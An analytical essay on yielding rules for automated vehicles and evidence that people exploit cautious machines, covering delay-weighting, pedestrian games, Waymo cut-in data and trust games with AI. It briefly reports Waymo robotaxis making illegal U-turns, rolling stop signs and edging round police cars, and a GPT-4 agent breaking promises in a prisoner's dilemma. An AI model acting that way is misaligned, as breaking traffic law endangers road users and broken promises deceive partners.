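
### Why adding up delays can fail a minority

Suppose that letting one human driver merge delays each car in a platoon of ten automated cars by 2 seconds, or 20 seconds in total, while refusing delays the driver by 15 seconds. Cars programmed to minimise total delay will refuse, because refusing saves 5 seconds overall. They will refuse every time, because the calculation is the same at every meeting. If a second platoon is close behind, it will refuse too, although the driver has already waited 15 seconds.

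A platoon of seven cars would let the driver in, because yielding would delay the cars by a total of 14 seconds and the driver would otherwise wait 15. A platoon of eight wouldn't, because the total delay would be 16 seconds, and with twenty cars it would be 40. In practice the driver would wait longer for a longer platoon to pass, but at a headway of 0.9 seconds each extra car adds only 0.9 seconds to that wait while adding 2 seconds to the platoon's total delay. Longer platoons are therefore still more likely to refuse.

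This hardly matters when few vehicles are automated, because if one machine doesn't give way to a driver, a considerate person behind it may. If vehicles are in random order, the chance that the next eight are all automated is 0.4 per cent when half of all vehicles are automated (α = 0.5) and 43 per cent when nine in ten are (α = 0.9).

Adding up everyone's delays can reasonably be defended. Someone who didn't know which of the eleven cars they would be in would expect to lose 1.4 seconds if the platoon refused to make room and 1.8 seconds if it made room, so they should prefer refusal. Over many journeys, everybody would spend some time on the slip road and some on the main lane, and everybody would lose less time overall if platoons refused.

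But this assumes that everyone merges on the same terms. An automated car on the slip road could radio the platoon in advance, giving it time to adjust gradually. If this halves the delay to 1 second per car, the total is 10 seconds against 15, and the same rule lets the automated car in. Human drivers would then have to wait for long platoons that let automated cars in, even though the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

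### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to give the human driver's time extra weight. In the example, the platoon makes room if each second of the driver's time counts for more than 1.33 (20/15) seconds of a passenger's. This is equivalent to an angle above 53° if the whole platoon counts as one actor. Longer platoons require a larger weight. For twenty cars, it is 1.67 if the driver's wait grows by 0.9 seconds with each additional car, and 2.67 if the wait stays at 15 seconds.

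Passengers in the autonomous cars could fairly object that they are people too. Toghi and colleagues gave autonomous and human-driven vehicles equal weight because both carry people or goods. It's hard to see why a second of a driver's time should be worth more than a second of a passenger's. Passengers may not mind giving way, though. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found in a representative German survey that people were willing to take some risks themselves to benefit other road users. But the survey asked about risk rather than delay, and it is easier to be generous when answering a survey than when running late.

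The objection is much weaker if the extra weight depends on how long somebody waits instead of who is driving. Most people would rather lose 2 seconds on ten occasions than 15 seconds at the end of a slip road with a barrier coming up. One way to reflect this is to square each delay before adding. The driver's 15 seconds become 225 and the ten cars' delays total 40, so the platoon makes room. Refusing would give the lower total only if at least 57 cars were delayed. A robotaxi passenger stuck on the slip road would get the same help. To be fair to people in the platoon, though, the software should count delay over a whole trip, because someone who passes ten busy slip roads could lose 20 seconds.

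The case is easier when some of the cars are empty, and robotaxis drive many of their miles without a rider. If five of the ten cars are empty, the passengers' total delay is 10 seconds, less than the driver's 15, so the platoon should make room even without giving the driver's time extra weight. The people waiting for the empty cars also lose some time, but counting half of that loss only raises the total to 15 seconds, equal to the driver's delay.

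A cap on waiting time prevents the worst outcome, in which platoon after platoon refuses to make room for the same driver. With a cap of 10 seconds, the first platoon has to make room, because the driver would otherwise wait 15. With a cap of 20 seconds, the first platoon can refuse but the second can't, since that would bring the wait to 30. The cap doesn't prevent waits shorter than the cap, however often they happen. It can also add to the total delay, which is 35 seconds if the first platoon refuses and the second makes room, compared with 20 if the first makes room.

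A cap on delays can answer the passengers' objection if it covers everyone, including passengers in the platoon and in merging automated cars. But if drivers arrive at the slip road every few seconds, no rule can keep both their waits and the platoon's delays short, so the road needs a signal or less traffic.

Taking turns avoids weighing one person's time against another's. If platoons made room at every second meeting, human drivers would lose 7.5 seconds on average and each automated car 1 second. The total delay per meeting would average 17.5 seconds, only 2.5 more than if the platoon always refused. Everyone on the slip road would get the same turns, whoever was driving, so the passengers would have little reason to complain. But an empty robotaxi would get the same turn as a full bus, and the platoons would have to share a record of whose turn it was.

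Buckman tested a more flexible version at a simulated junction. A central computer scheduled vehicles in order of arrival, then let neighbours in the queue swap places if both preferred it, given their social value orientations. A prosocial vehicle accepted a longer wait if the swap saved the other vehicle more time than the prosocial one lost. The average wait was 5.25 seconds without swaps, 4.94 with swaps among selfish vehicles, and 4.07 when all were prosocial.

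When vehicles go in order of arrival, a platoon can't take a human driver's place just by being longer. But Buckman's computer swapped places without the drivers' consent. The simulation assumed that the computer could observe how selfish or prosocial each driver was. Selfish vehicles gained more from the swaps than prosocial ones, so a driver known for patience could end up waiting more often.

All three repairs cause less delay if the platoon can choose where to open the gap. If it opens in front of the last three cars, those cars lose a combined 6 seconds, and the driver waits about 6 seconds for the other seven to pass at a headway of 0.9 seconds. The total is about 12 seconds, so even under a rule that only adds up delays, this is better than refusing, provided the slip road is long enough for the driver to reach the gap.

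## Do people take advantage of cautious machines?

A driver who knows that a platoon of automated vehicles will always open a gap has little reason to wait for one. Rules for when machines give way can therefore change the human behaviour they were designed for. There is some evidence that people take advantage of machines more than of each other, though it is much clearer in games played for money than on the road.

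### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

The best-known version of this worry concerns pedestrians. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, treated crossing the street as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait for cars today, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is never drunk and follows the law. Millard-Ball argued that in a city full of such cars, people could cross wherever they liked, as long as the cars had enough distance to brake.

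UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball's description of crossing as an "instantaneous probability calculation". Let T be the value of the time saved by crossing now, H the harm of being hit, and q the chance that the car doesn't yield. A person crosses if

q · H < T.

If T is 20 and H is 100,000, the threshold for q is 20/100,000 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If one human driver in a hundred fails to yield, the expected harm is 1,000, so the person waits. If one automated car in a million fails to yield, the expected harm is 0.1, so the person crosses.

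The result depends heavily on H, the size of the harm. If H is measured in seconds, a harm of 100,000 is a little over a day, and most people would give up more than that to avoid being run over. If the harm is 100 million seconds, or about three years, the threshold drops to one in five million, so even a failure rate of one in a million would deter people.

The chance q also depends on how far away the car is. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 21 metres to stop. It will hit somebody who steps out 15 metres ahead, however cautious its software is.

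Pedestrians also need to know which cars are automated. If they can't tell, they face the average failure rate, 0.01 × (1 − α) + 0.000001 × α, which falls below 0.0002 only when the automated share, α, passes 98 per cent. Until then, fear of the remaining human drivers protects the automated cars as well. But if automated cars are easy to recognise, people can take advantage of them from the first one on the road.

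Millard-Ball expected the cars to be slow in city centres as a result, and in the UC Santa Cruz article compares the passenger's experience to a drive among unaccompanied five-year-olds. Slow journeys could put people off automated cars, or persuade planners to fence off the pavements. But some of the pedestrians' behaviour wouldn't be exploitation, because those who stop giving way at crossings where they have priority are only using a right they already had.

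Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried a version of the game with a real automated car and 27 pedestrians, who each crossed its path 20 times. The car didn't always yield. For safety, its speed was limited to 0.2 metres a second, about a seventh of walking pace. An operator on board could cut the power, and had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

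Soni and Fox estimated that the pedestrians treated a collision as no worse than losing 3 seconds, based on the points at which they gave way. The researchers would expect a figure in the millions in real traffic. People evidently push harder when they believe that somebody will stop the car in time, but we can't tell from a test this slow how many would push in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

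### Cutting in front of a Waymo

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used 25,906 recordings of real traffic, each about nine seconds long, made by Waymo's cars on American roads. In 706 cases, a human driver changed lanes to get in front of the Waymo car, and in 3,172, a human driver got in front of another human-driven car nearby. For each case, they measured the gap between the back of the car cutting in and the front of the car behind it, at the moment the first car entered the lane.

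The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars.

| Gap to the car behind | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

In front of the Waymo car, 68.0 per cent of gaps were under 10 metres, compared with 51.8 per cent in front of human-driven cars. But gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were less common in front of the Waymo car. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that its reliable braking may prevent gaps from getting that small. The gaps in front of human-driven cars also varied more, at both the short and long ends, which might only mean that those cases came from a wider mix of roads.

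The two groups differed in where and how fast people were driving. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were going a median of 51.7 km/h, against 37.7 km/h for the others, and more of them were at highway speeds. When Alhuraish and colleagues kept only the cases in which the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h, the median gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed doesn't explain the whole difference. At 50 km/h, though, a car covers the remaining 1.74 metres in only an eighth of a second. The type of road may also still differ between the groups, since traffic can move at 50 km/h on a busy freeway or a clear city street, and drivers may accept different gaps on each.

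Alhuraish and colleagues also acknowledge that Waymo's cars leave more space in front of them, which may affect where people cut in. The data can't show whether drivers cut in front of a Waymo more often than in front of other cars, because each recording has one Waymo and many other cars.

There are two proposed explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be exploiting the automated car because they expect it not to contest the gap, or they may have correctly judged that the risk is lower. If a Waymo brakes more reliably than a person, a gap of 7.6 metres in front of it may be as safe as 9.6 metres in front of a human driver.

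Alhuraish and colleagues report that drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were a median of 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of a human-driven car. They interpret this as exploitation, with drivers closing in on the Waymo and expecting it to accommodate them. But a car that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away. In 91.4 per cent of the Waymo cases, the gap wasn't closing when the driver entered the lane, which looks more like ordinary overtaking.

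The automated car also slowed only slightly, by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after somebody cut in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. Either explanation could account for these results, and drivers may have had different reasons.

### The same driver with and without a "self-driving" sticker

Waymo's cars drive differently from people, so other drivers might be responding to how the cars move rather than to the fact that they're automated. Soni, Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022) by using the same car and the same professional driver throughout. (This is a different Soni from the one who tested pedestrians.) For the "automated" runs, they put a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the wheel low down, where his hands were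 harder to see.

Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands. In each run, the test car approached at 40 km/h while the participant waited in a car park. He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. This gave his critical gap in seconds, though he didn't pull out. He then followed the test car for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down.

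After a practice run, each man met the car three times as a human-driven vehicle and six times as an automated one. Before the last three automated runs, he read a short text. Half the participants read that the car avoided risks, could detect everything around it and predicted other road users accurately. The other half read that it couldn't always detect its surroundings fully, which sometimes led to unsafe situations.

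Critical gaps were significantly smaller when the car appeared to be automated. Among those who read the favourable description, the mean fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, so at 40 km/h they would have pulled out with the car about 14 metres closer. After overtaking, drivers moved back in with a gap of 1.3 seconds when they had read the favourable text, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had read nothing. The unfavourable text had no significant effect. Participants explained that they could see a person in the car who would take over if something went wrong, and that the road was too simple for the car to make mistakes.

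The differences appeared only when the test car was behind the participant or approaching, so that it would have had to keep its distance. When participants had to keep the distance themselves, while following the car or steering round it, Soni and colleagues found no significant difference (though other researchers have found that people follow automated cars more closely). This fits the idea that people exploit cautious machines, since they took more room only where the other car would have to adjust. It fits just as well with people revising their estimate of the risk, because those are also the situations where the machine's braking matters.

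The sample was small, and unusual in that most of the men worked in science or engineering. The group that read the favourable text started with larger gaps than the other group and still had larger gaps afterwards, so some of the fall may have been chance. Alhuraish and colleagues cite the test as confirming deliberate exploitation, but Soni and colleagues claimed only a potential for it.

### Exploiting machines for money

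A driver may take a smaller gap because they expect the machine to yield or because they care less about inconveniencing it. In a game, experimenters can tell these reasons apart by asking players what they expect their partner to do.

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine online experiments in which people played a game once, for real money, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The researchers told most players paired with an AI that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

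The clearest result comes from a trust game. The first player could stop, which gave each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chose either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. At 2 cents a point, betraying the first player earned an extra 60 cents. 75 per cent of second players chose the even split when the first player was a person, but only 34 per cent did when it was an AI. Yet about as many had expected an AI to trust them (83 per cent) as had expected a person to (79 per cent). When they chose, second players already knew that the first player had trusted them, so they had no risk left to misjudge.

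People also cooperated less with AI than with humans in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, where they had to choose without knowing their partner's move. To check whether people just wanted to beat the machine, Karpus and colleagues used a stag hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner earns you more than they get but less than you would get by cooperating. People cooperated about as often with AI as with humans in this game, so they were willing to exploit machines for more money but not to give up money just to beat them.

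In another game, a partner could take a risk for the player despite having nothing extra to gain, and the player could then repay or exploit that partner. Of the players who reached that choice, 43 per cent repaid a person and 22 per cent repaid an AI. Players who exploited an AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

The AI agents in these games had no use for their points, so it is hard to say that exploiting them hurt anyone. In some repeat experiments, the researchers told players that the AI earned money for an institution, and players still exploited it in the trust game. In chicken, however, players cooperated more in the repeat experiments than before, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to greater caution during the pandemic. People may also care more about a passenger than about an institution, so they might treat an empty robotaxi the way they treated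 these agents but be more considerate of one with a family inside.

More recent evidence comes from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In all five games studied, people made decisions that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. One of the games was a coordination game, so a wish to exploit the partner may not explain all of the difference.

### Japan and the United States

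How people treat machines may depend on where they live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played those games in the 2021 experiments. The table gives the percentage who cooperated.

| Game | US, with a person | US, with AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI |
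|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The paper describes exploitation of cooperative machines as absent in Japan, but the data don't establish this. Japanese players cooperated somewhat less with AI than with humans in the trust game, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance.

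Japanese players also felt guiltier about exploiting an AI than Americans did. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Americans who had exploited a person rated it at 1.5. Guilt may be what holds people back, but the study can't show that, since the players reported their feelings after making their choice. The study does suggest that people's readiness to exploit machines varies between countries, so a rule for when machines should give way might work in Japan but encourage more exploitation in the United States.

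### Contributing less when machines contribute

People can also take advantage of machines by leaving work to them. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models this with a collective-risk game. Each of six group members can give up a tenth of their money. If at least three contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability r.

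Some members were machines that contributed with a fixed probability p. The others represented people but were also simulated, and they changed their behaviour by copying whoever was earning more. The table describes what these simulated people did when the risk of losing everything was high.

| Group | What the simulated people did |
|---|---|
| 4 people, 2 machines | Mostly contributed, and the group usually succeeded |
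| 3 people, 3 machines | Contributed when the machines seldom did, and stopped when the machines usually did |
| 2 people, 4 machines | Never contributed |

Evenly divided groups failed more often in the middle range, where people had stopped contributing but the machines weren't yet reliable enough to succeed without them. When the risk was high, adding cooperative machines sometimes made a group less successful, even if it could have succeeded without them. When the risk was low, adding machines generally helped, because people had been contributing little anyway.

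The result for two people and four machines follows from an assumption in the model, so it does not show that people give up once they are a minority. In the model's equations, the machines in a group either all contribute or all hold back. If all four contribute, the group succeeds without any help. If none do, the group has at most two of the three contributors it needs. A person who contributes therefore loses money without changing whether the group succeeds.

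If each machine decided independently, a person's contribution could matter. With p at one half, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that exactly two of the four machines contribute, in which case one person's contribution would save the group. If the risk r is 90 per cent, contributing costs a person 10 per cent of their money for an expected gain of about 34 per cent, so people would have a good reason to contribute despite being outnumbered. Machines that all run the same software may therefore discourage people more than an equally cooperative but more varied group would.

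There is less evidence from real people. Terrucha and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three people played with three artificial agents chosen for their success in previous games. These mixed groups succeeded no more often than groups of six people, but the people in them kept more money on average. This is consistent with people contributing less when machines contribute, but the evidence is indirect.

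### Would exploitation grow with more machines?

The one-off games can't show how people behave when they meet the same kind of machine every day. In Soni and colleagues' field test, drivers who had to slow down behind the "automated" car before overtaking left less room when moving back in front of it as the runs went on, but drivers who overtook without slowing showed no such trend. Each man met the car in that form only six times.

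In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people meet a simulated automated car 36 times, on a highway, at a junction and at a roundabout. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers designed the car to slow the human driver down. This worked at first, but by the end the online participants yielded less often and the drivers got further along the road. The drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so they probably weren't just getting better at the simulator.

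This shows people can learn to get past a machine whose responses don't change. But the car was pushy rather than cautious, people lost only points when they crashed, and nobody met a human-driven car that behaved the same way. People might learn to get past any predictable driver.

People would also be slow to learn from experience alone that a car is safe to step in front of. A pedestrian would need about 15,000 crossings without a failure, or about four years at ten a day, to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 5,000. Most people will rely on what they hear, and in Soni and colleagues' test, people accepted smaller gaps after a favourable description of the cars. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that publicly promising benevolent AI could encourage people to exploit it. If a company advertises how reliably its cars stop, people may therefore learn to push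 in front of them sooner than they would from experience.

Even if each driver learns to take more from machines, the total loss may not keep rising as the automated share, α, grows. If vehicles are in random order, a driver has nine times as many machines for neighbours when α is 0.9 as when it is 0.1, but each machine meets human drivers only a ninth as often. The total number of meetings between drivers and machines is proportional to α(1 − α), which is highest when half the vehicles are automated and is the same at 0.9 as at 0.1. Drivers would have to take about 2.8 times as much at each meeting for the total loss to be greater at 0.9 than at 0.5.

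Unlike human drivers, pedestrians don't become rarer as cars become automated. The number of automated cars they could step in front of grows in proportion to α, so Millard-Ball's problem keeps getting worse until every car is automated. If pedestrians can't tell automated cars from human-driven ones, the problem may hardly appear until almost all the human drivers have gone, and then appear quite suddenly.

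## How firm should a machine be with people?

If people step out in front of automated cars because the cars always stop, a company could deter them by programming its cars to sometimes drive on, and advertising the fact. In the earlier example, a pedestrian waits once the chance that the car won't yield is above one in 5,000, so the cars would need to drive on only slightly more often than that. But some people step into the road by mistake, and if a million did so in a year, the cars would run over about 200 of them. Death is a grossly disproportionate penalty for trying to save a few seconds, and most of those killed would be pedestrians, because drivers are protected by their cars.

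A machine that always gives way also harms people who have done nothing wrong. On a single-lane street carrying 600 vehicles an hour, a car that stops for 30 seconds because its software can't work out who should go first holds up about five others. And in games played for money, people take more from machines they expect to cooperate.

A machine should be hard to push around, but it should not use the threat of injury to get its way. This is difficult in a game of chicken, because a person who knows the machine will brake in time has no selfish reason to back down. The machine therefore needs a way to be firm that doesn't depend on people fearing injury.

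### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

There is some evidence that people respond well to a machine that looks after its own interests, at least when nobody can get hurt. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play the prisoner's dilemma with each other or with AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The preprint, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), gives the payoffs in points, with the player's own first:

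| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 70, 70 | 10, 80 |
| Player defects | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and earned 0.06 yuan a point. Before choosing, each player sent two short messages. There were eight groups of 144 people. Four groups knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the other four knew only that their partners could be either.

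The three kinds of agent differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent was told to maximise both players' payoffs and care about its partner's feelings. The selfish agent was told to maximise its own payoff and care about nothing else. "Fair" here means mildly selfish, as the fair agent was told to maximise its own payoff but also to care about fairness and value its partner's payoffs and feelings, though less than its own. No agent was instructed to cooperate, defect or break a promise.

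The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often people cooperated with each agent than people in the same setting cooperated with each other.

| Agent | People knew it was a machine | People didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Cooperative | 16.9 | 6.3 |
| Selfish | 26.5 | 12.5 |

Neither difference for the fair agent was statistically significant, but people may still have treated it differently from a person. With disclosure, the confidence interval runs from 13.1 points less cooperation to 5.4 points more. Disclosure seems to have hurt the cooperative and selfish agents much more than the fair one. But the human pairs may also have cooperated less when they suspected each other of being machines, which would shrink the gaps in the right-hand column.

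People cooperated less with the cooperative agent, even though they had the least to gain by defecting against it. Defecting earns an extra 10 points against a partner who cooperates, as this agent almost always did, and 30 against one who defects. People's beliefs about others may explain more than the payoffs do. When Wang and colleagues asked participants to guess how often others in their group had cooperated, those who had played the fair agent gave the highest estimates. Those who had played the cooperative agent were split between expecting others to return its cooperation and expecting them to exploit it. They also rated the cooperative agent less intelligent than the fair one but more trustworthy and likeable, so people can evidently take advantage of a machine they like.

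With these payoffs, a little selfishness can make an agent firm. An agent with a social value orientation of about 27° gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own. If it expects its partner to cooperate, it cooperates too, because it gives up 10 points and its partner gains 60, which it values at 30. If it expects its partner to defect, it defects, because cooperating would mean giving up 30 points for a partner's gain of 40, which it values at only 20. An agent that gave both payoffs equal weight would cooperate in both cases, so its partner could exploit it every time.

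In computer tests without messages, the fair GPT-4 agent cooperated 96 per cent of the time with a program that always cooperated and 41 per cent of the time with one that always defected. The cooperative GPT-4 agent cooperated 100 per cent of the time with the first program and 95 per cent with the second.

The fair agent sometimes broke promises to cooperate with people. Experts who read its reasoning said it did so mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. People cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, but this is weak evidence that breaking promises helps, because it's a correlation across three agents that also differed in other ways. An agent could be just as firm, and more honest, by promising to cooperate only if it expects the same in return.

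Another problem is that the experiment's groups were in different cities. Among people who knew what kind of partner they had, the fair agent's group was in Xi'an and the other three were in Kunming. Among those who didn't, the fair agent's group and the human pairs were in Xi'an and the other two groups were in Taiyuan. The cooperative agent can be compared with human partners in the same city only when people knew, and the fair agent only when they didn't. Both comparisons support the main finding. But the fair and cooperative agents never faced students from the same city, so local differences could account for part of the gap between them.

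### A pedestrian and a vehicle at a crossing

Players in that experiment had minutes to talk, but two people meeting at a crossing have seconds. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a faster game, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths, and each used two keys to speed up or slow down. Both started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second they spent changing speed. The first to cross earned 50 more. If they collided, the vehicle's score became −100 and the pedestrian's −150. In total, 96 people played 3,456 games against each other, each lasting about six seconds.

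Yang and colleagues then tested five small, fast language models, from DeepSeek, Google, ByteDance, Meta and OpenAI. At 6,924 moments in the recorded games, they let a model take over one player for two seconds. They used a neural network to estimate how likely a collision had become and how likely the model's player was to cross first. Given a plain description of the game, three of the models raised the risk of collision without improving their chance of going first. Another raised both the risk and its chance of going first, and OpenAI's model lowered both.

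A prompt describing the model as more afraid of a collision than eager to cross reduced collisions, but the models then went first less often than people had. At these moments the human players had sped up a third of the time, while OpenAI's model, with this prompt, did so only 11 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues looked for something better than caution by comparing games that had gone well with games that had gone badly, and they found three principles.

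**Predictable outcomes.** In good games, it soon became clear who would go first. A neural network estimated the probabilities of the three possible outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision) throughout each game, and the researchers calculated their entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

h = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

The value of h is 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.16 when one has a probability of 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. In good games, the sum of h over time usually stayed below 5.27, equivalent to about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty. The prompt included an instruction for the model to break the deadlock with a clear move if the sum rose above that level.

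One player should claim priority while the other yields. Yang and colleagues used players' speeds to estimate each one's social value orientation, an angle that is low for pushing ahead and high for holding back. In good games the two angles added up to about 90°. If the sum was close to 180°, both players were holding back and the model was supposed to go. If it was close to zero, both were pushing ahead and the model was supposed to slow down. The sum alone doesn't show whether one player has yielded, because two players approaching at similar speeds may each score about 45°, which also adds up to 90°.

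A player who started closer or faster usually went first, so the prompt told the model to speed up if it had that advantage. Later in the game, the prompt told the vehicle to be more assertive than the pedestrian because the vehicle would lose less in a crash.

This last instruction describes how people played the game, but it is a poor guide for real streets because it gives priority to whoever would lose less in a collision. In the game, the pedestrian lost only one and a half times as much as the vehicle. A real collision may kill the pedestrian and leave the car needing a new bumper, so the same reasoning would favour the car even more, and an empty robotaxi most of all. A car that took priority on these grounds would be threatening the pedestrian, even if it would never carry out the threat.

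The rule helped when two copies of the same software met. They scored much better with it because it made one go and the other wait. Such meetings will be common on a mostly automated road. But a rule based on who arrived first, or on legal priority, could also break the tie without favouring the stronger party.

Language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the decisions of DeepSeek's model under each prompt. Another 24 people then played against those networks. The version with the three principles produced a combined score 43 per cent higher than pairs of people had achieved. The percentages in the paper and its one reported score for the human side imply roughly these averages:

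| Opponent | Person's score | Opponent's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Cautious version | 60 | 47 | 107 |
| Version with the three principles | 68 | 52 | 120 |

The cautious machine also beat human pairs by about 28 per cent, so avoiding collisions accounts for much of the improvement. People did even better against the more decisive machine, so its firmness didn't leave them worse off in this game. This may be because they wasted fewer points on speeding up and slowing down.

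The experiment doesn't show whether being firm stops people from exploiting a machine, because participants believed they were playing other people or a program hidden among them. Someone who knows they're facing a machine that avoids collisions might race it to the crossing every time.

### How to measure caution

Engineers can measure a car's caution by comparing its gaps and waiting times with those of human drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, made this comparison for Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. They tested the system in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track and gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the results depended only on its decisions.

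In one test, Autoware followed a car that pulled away, drove at a steady speed and then stopped. Liu and colleagues recorded the smallest time headway while the car ahead was at a steady speed, which they calculated as the gap between the two cars divided by Autoware's speed. They classified the results as follows:

| Headway | Category |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5 s | Aggressive |
| 0.5 to 0.9 s | Assertive |
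| 0.9 to 2.2 s | Normal |
| 2.2 to 3.0 s | Conservative |
| Over 3.0 s | Ultra-conservative |

The normal range covers the usual settings of adaptive cruise control and the average gap that people leave on highways, 1.42 seconds. Autoware's median gap was 8.51 seconds, and its shortest in 120 runs was 5.54. At 30 km/h, 8.51 seconds is about 71 metres. A lane of cars driving this way would carry roughly 400 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,000 for human drivers, and other drivers would constantly cut into the gaps.

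For pedestrian crossings, Liu and colleagues timed how long the car waited after a pedestrian had left its path. They classed waits of less than 1 second as aggressive, 1.5 to 2 seconds as normal, and 5 seconds or more as ultra-conservative. Autoware waited at least 2 seconds in 140 of 150 runs.

This caution didn't make Autoware safe. It passed only 6 of 14 tests, and in simulated city traffic it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Some of the crashes happened because it was too firm. On roundabouts, where it had priority, it didn't slow down for a driver who was clearly about to pull out, and reacted only once the other vehicle was in its path. It hit the merging vehicle in 46 per cent of those test runs. A car may take its right of way only while its software keeps checking whether the other driver will yield.

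Autoware was therefore too timid in one situation and too aggressive in another. It left too much space behind a car that posed little danger, and at roundabouts it left too little room for a driver who was about to make a mistake. Making the whole system bolder would fix its following distance but make its behavior at roundabouts worse.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo made its robotaxis drive more assertively in 2025. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and argued that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

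According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), passengers found that Waymo's cars had begun to hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. It also lists illegal U-turns and "California stops", in which a car slows at a stop sign without fully stopping. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes. A pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

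These complaints cover two different kinds of behaviour. A car that moves off once a pedestrian has cleared its path takes nothing from them, though it may startle them if it leaves a gap of less than a second. Rolling through a stop sign reduces the protection the sign gives everyone else. Ludwick's argument about disruption supports moving off promptly but not breaking traffic law. None of these reports gives counts of such incidents from before and after the change, so they can't show how much of the lawbreaking the change caused.

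In November 2026, a Waymo tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how the car edged towards an opening beside them and hesitated. One officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to its place in the queue. The software may have been too assertive, or it may have failed to recognise what the officers were doing. Either way, the car gave way when somebody physically blocked it, as a cautious machine should. Potter also mentions a rider who was stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes, so the fleet was still blocking people too.

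### Firmness without threats

A car can be firm by showing early what it is going to do. At 50 km/h, it needs about 39 metres to stop gently, compared with 21 if it brakes hard. If it is going to yield, it should start slowing well before the 39-metre point. If it has priority and is going to proceed, it can hold a steady speed at that distance, so that a pedestrian can tell what it will do before either of them has to take a risk. It must still stop for anyone who steps out.

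Yang and colleagues' results support this. Adding only the principle of predictable outcomes to the prompt lowered the estimated risk of collision, and people scored well against the version that used all three principles. But a clear signal helps only people who want to know whose turn it is, not those who want to exploit the machine, since they already know it will stop.

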